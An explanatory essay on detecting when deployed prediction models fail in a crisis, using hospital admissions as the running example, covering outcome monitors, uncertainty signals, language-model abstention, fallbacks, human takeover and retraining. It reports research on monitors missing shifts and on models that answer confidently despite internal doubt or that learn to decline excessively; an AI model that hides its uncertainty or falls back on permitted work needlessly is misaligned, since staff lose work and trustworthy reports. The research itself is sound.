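Only patient outcomes can reveal that the model has begun to miss more patients. Hospital admissions are recorded within hours, whereas deaths may take weeks. If 90 patients a day need a bed and the model normally misses 10% of them, it will miss about nine a day, give or take three. If a new infection doubled the miss rate, the model would miss about 18 on the first day, which would be hard to attribute to chance. Admissions can mislead, however, because staff send home patients they would otherwise admit when the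 wards are full. If staff simply follow the model, they also send home the patients it misses, and those mistakes are not recorded.

Even a monitor that uses outcomes can miss a massive shift, as Szabadváry (2026) showed in *Conformal Blindness* for a monitor based on conformal prediction. In that example, inputs and answers shift together and keep their old relationship, so the miss does little harm. Szabadváry's *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) has a more worrying case, in which images of letters replaced images of digits without setting off the monitor. Szabadváry picked the letters to have matching scores, so the test shows only that such a miss is possible.

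### Uncertainty and disagreement

A hospital can use a model's confidence score to flag even the first unusual patient. It sets a threshold that 95% of ordinary cases pass and sends any case below it to a nurse. This catches ambiguous cases but misses those where the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the standard early test of whether a model's uncertainty estimates can reveal unfamiliar conditions. It compared several ways of estimating uncertainty on images, text and advertising data, including 80 distortions of the same photographs. As the distortions grew, the estimates got worse under every method. Adjusting a model's confidence to fit ordinary data worked well on that data but poorly on heavily distorted data. On a simple digit-reading task, most methods gave confident answers even when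 the pictures contained no digits.

The best method overall was to train several networks from different random starting points and average their predictions. Five networks gave most of the benefit. A hospital can also send a case to a person when the networks disagree. This catches cases where the training data support several different answers, but misses those where every model extrapolates in the same way. For example, five decision trees trained only on days at or below 34°C may all treat 40°C like 32°C and therefore agree.

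Later work suggests that these signals measure the wrong thing. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. A detector using the network's internal features scored 0.537 at separating dogs from familiar images, where guessing scores 0.5. The network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Using larger models, adding data and averaging several networks did not remove the problem. Similarly, an admissions model trained on data without heatstroke cases would not need to learn what distinguishes heatstroke from other fevers.

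Newer detectors do well on inputs that look nothing like the training data. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports one that, when set to accept 95% of familiar images, also accepts 18% of texture images and 61% of images of unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones. Many crisis patients would likewise be unfamiliar cases that resemble familiar ones.

### Language models that decline to answer

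A general reasoning model can answer "I don't know." In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer, including some about events after their training. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Extra training in reasoning made models decline 24% less often on average, and these models sometimes gave a firm answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often have an internal sign that a problem is unsolvable but still fail to decline.

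Those models are now old, and some current ones are far more cautious. On the factual questions in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it did not get right. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, was right on 68% of questions, but its net score of 46 implies that it was wrong on about 22%, or roughly two-thirds of those it did not get right. A buyer who chooses a model by accuracy alone may get one that seldom declines to answer.

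Developers can train this caution directly. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, gave a model a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and *c* for falling back, such as by saying "I don't know". With these rewards, attempting an answer pays only if the chance of success is above *c*. Ordinary training often collapsed into always falling back, because a model that never tries gets no signal that trying could pay. The team instead maximised

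(1 − *c*) × log(chance of success) + *c* × log(chance of no error)

The first term falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, which keeps pushing the model to try. On competition mathematics, a small model trained this way cut its errors from 79.1% to 8.9% in its most cautious setting, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 points. However, it also declined about 73 more of every 100 attempts, and someone else would have to deal with those. In the game Minesweeper, a moderate reward for playing safe raised success from 67% to 77% and cut errors from 17% to 6%. The researchers did not test long tasks or large models.

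### Outside signals and false alarms

News from outside can reveal a relationship shift before any outcomes arrive. A hospital can set this up in three steps:

1. List the events that would break the model's assumptions, such as a heat emergency or cancelled surgery.
2. Name an official source for each and someone to check it every shift.
3. Agree what changes when the event is declared.

This misses crises that nobody has declared. In Atlanta, streets flooded before the weather service issued an alert.

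Statistical alarms have the opposite problem, because crises are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of crisis hours and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal hours, and 0.1% of hours are crises. In a million hours, it raises 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones:

share of alarms that are correct = 950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

Staff will probably start ignoring alarms if they find that ten out of eleven are false. But a 9% chance of a crisis is enough to justify a simple precaution, such as phoning a senior nurse, even if it does not justify switching the model off. The same detector's alarms are more reliable when combined with an official warning. If a heat warning means that 20% of the coming hours will be crisis hours, 96% of the alarms are correct.

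### Choosing the fallback

| Fallback | Suits | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Systems that are safe when idle | Others need the system, or it stops in their way |
| Use a simpler rule | Problems where a known relationship still holds | The crisis has broken that relationship too |
| Hand over to a person | Slow problems and people in practice | Seconds matter, or many systems hand over at once |
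| Carry on with wider margins | Moderate errors where spare capacity is cheap | The error exceeds the margin, or the margin is too wide to guide anyone |

A halted driverless car is safe for its passengers but can block an ambulance. During the French lockdown, the simple rule of treating every day as a Saturday did worse than the model it might have replaced. Wider margins would be the natural choice for a bed forecast, since a few empty beds do little harm, but they do not help with triage, where each patient either goes home or stays.

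In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out how to choose a response to failures in industrial plants. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. An aircraft in flight has to be kept stable instead. When a failure unfolds within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. If nobody can make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concluded, nobody should build the plant. She also wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously", whereas an admissions model that fills in a missing date and continues makes the failure harder to notice.

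### Whether people can take over

Handing control to a person is the most common plan, and Bainbridge explained why it often works poorly. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may have only a beginner's skill. Even motivated people can pay attention to a screen where little happens for only about half an hour. Plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. The problem is also likely to be harder than usual, because the machine has just failed to handle it.

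Bainbridge's argument drew on process plants and aircraft. Strauch's later review, *Ironies of Automation*, finds that the problems she described are still unresolved. Direct evidence on AI is recent and mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who search the bowel for growths. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before AI arrived, and in 22.4% of those done without AI in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in patients could explain some of the fall.

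A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but the gain that remained after AI disappeared when the team adjusted for differences between the doctors. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, and the results do not rule out a moderate loss of skill. Neither study tested a sudden takeover in an emergency, so a hospital would have to measure that itself.

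### Retraining on the first days of a crisis

Operators can retrain a model on data from the new conditions instead of replacing it. Subasri and colleagues found that retraining whenever the monitor raised an alarm significantly improved predictions during the pandemic. Retraining early in a crisis is risky, however, because the few cases available may be unrepresentative.

Suppose the old model gives a certain kind of patient a 30% chance of needing a bed, and the crisis raises the true figure to 40%. If *b* is this gap and σ² is the variance of a single outcome, an estimate from *n* new patients has a smaller expected squared error than the old figure when

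*n* > σ² / *b*²

Here that means 0.24/0.01, or 24 patients. If the true figure rises only to 33%, the hospital needs about 250. It can therefore learn about large changes within days, but for small ones it should keep the old figure or combine it with the new data, giving the new data more weight as they accumulate. Updating a model with dozens of inputs takes far more patients because many such figures must be re-estimated.

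Training on more early cases does not help if later cases differ from them. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccination, which would greatly overestimate the risk of death afterwards. Hospitals should keep the old version of a model running alongside the new one and be ready to switch back as conditions return to normal.

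### What the fallback needs

A fallback needs enough capacity for the worst hour. In a hypothetical example, an admissions model refers 5% of 300 patients to a nurse on an ordinary day. At six minutes each, the reviews take an hour and a half. If the model refers 60% of 350 patients in a heatwave, they take 21 hours. A more cautious model would refer even more patients, and other systems may be handing over to the same people, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco.

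Staff who take over when an AI system fails also need practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator where that is impractical. A hospital could have triage staff assess some patients every week before seeing the model's answer. This would keep their skills up, show how accurate they are without the model, and provide outcomes that the model has not influenced. Full drills should include conditions that ordinary shifts lack, such as missing records and several systems failing together. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, Bainbridge advised training people in general problem-solving strategies as well as set responses. She thought operators of the most reliable automation might need the most training, because they get the least experience.

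Finally, someone must have the authority to switch the system off. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* mentions a Clinical Intelligence Committee at the health service whose hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in 2020. A committee can decide whether to retire a model, but on the night of a heatwave, the decision to switch it off should belong to a named person on each shift who knows which signs justify doing so and can act without asking permission. That person also needs a way to stop the model when the network is down and a list of checks to complete before anyone turns it back on.
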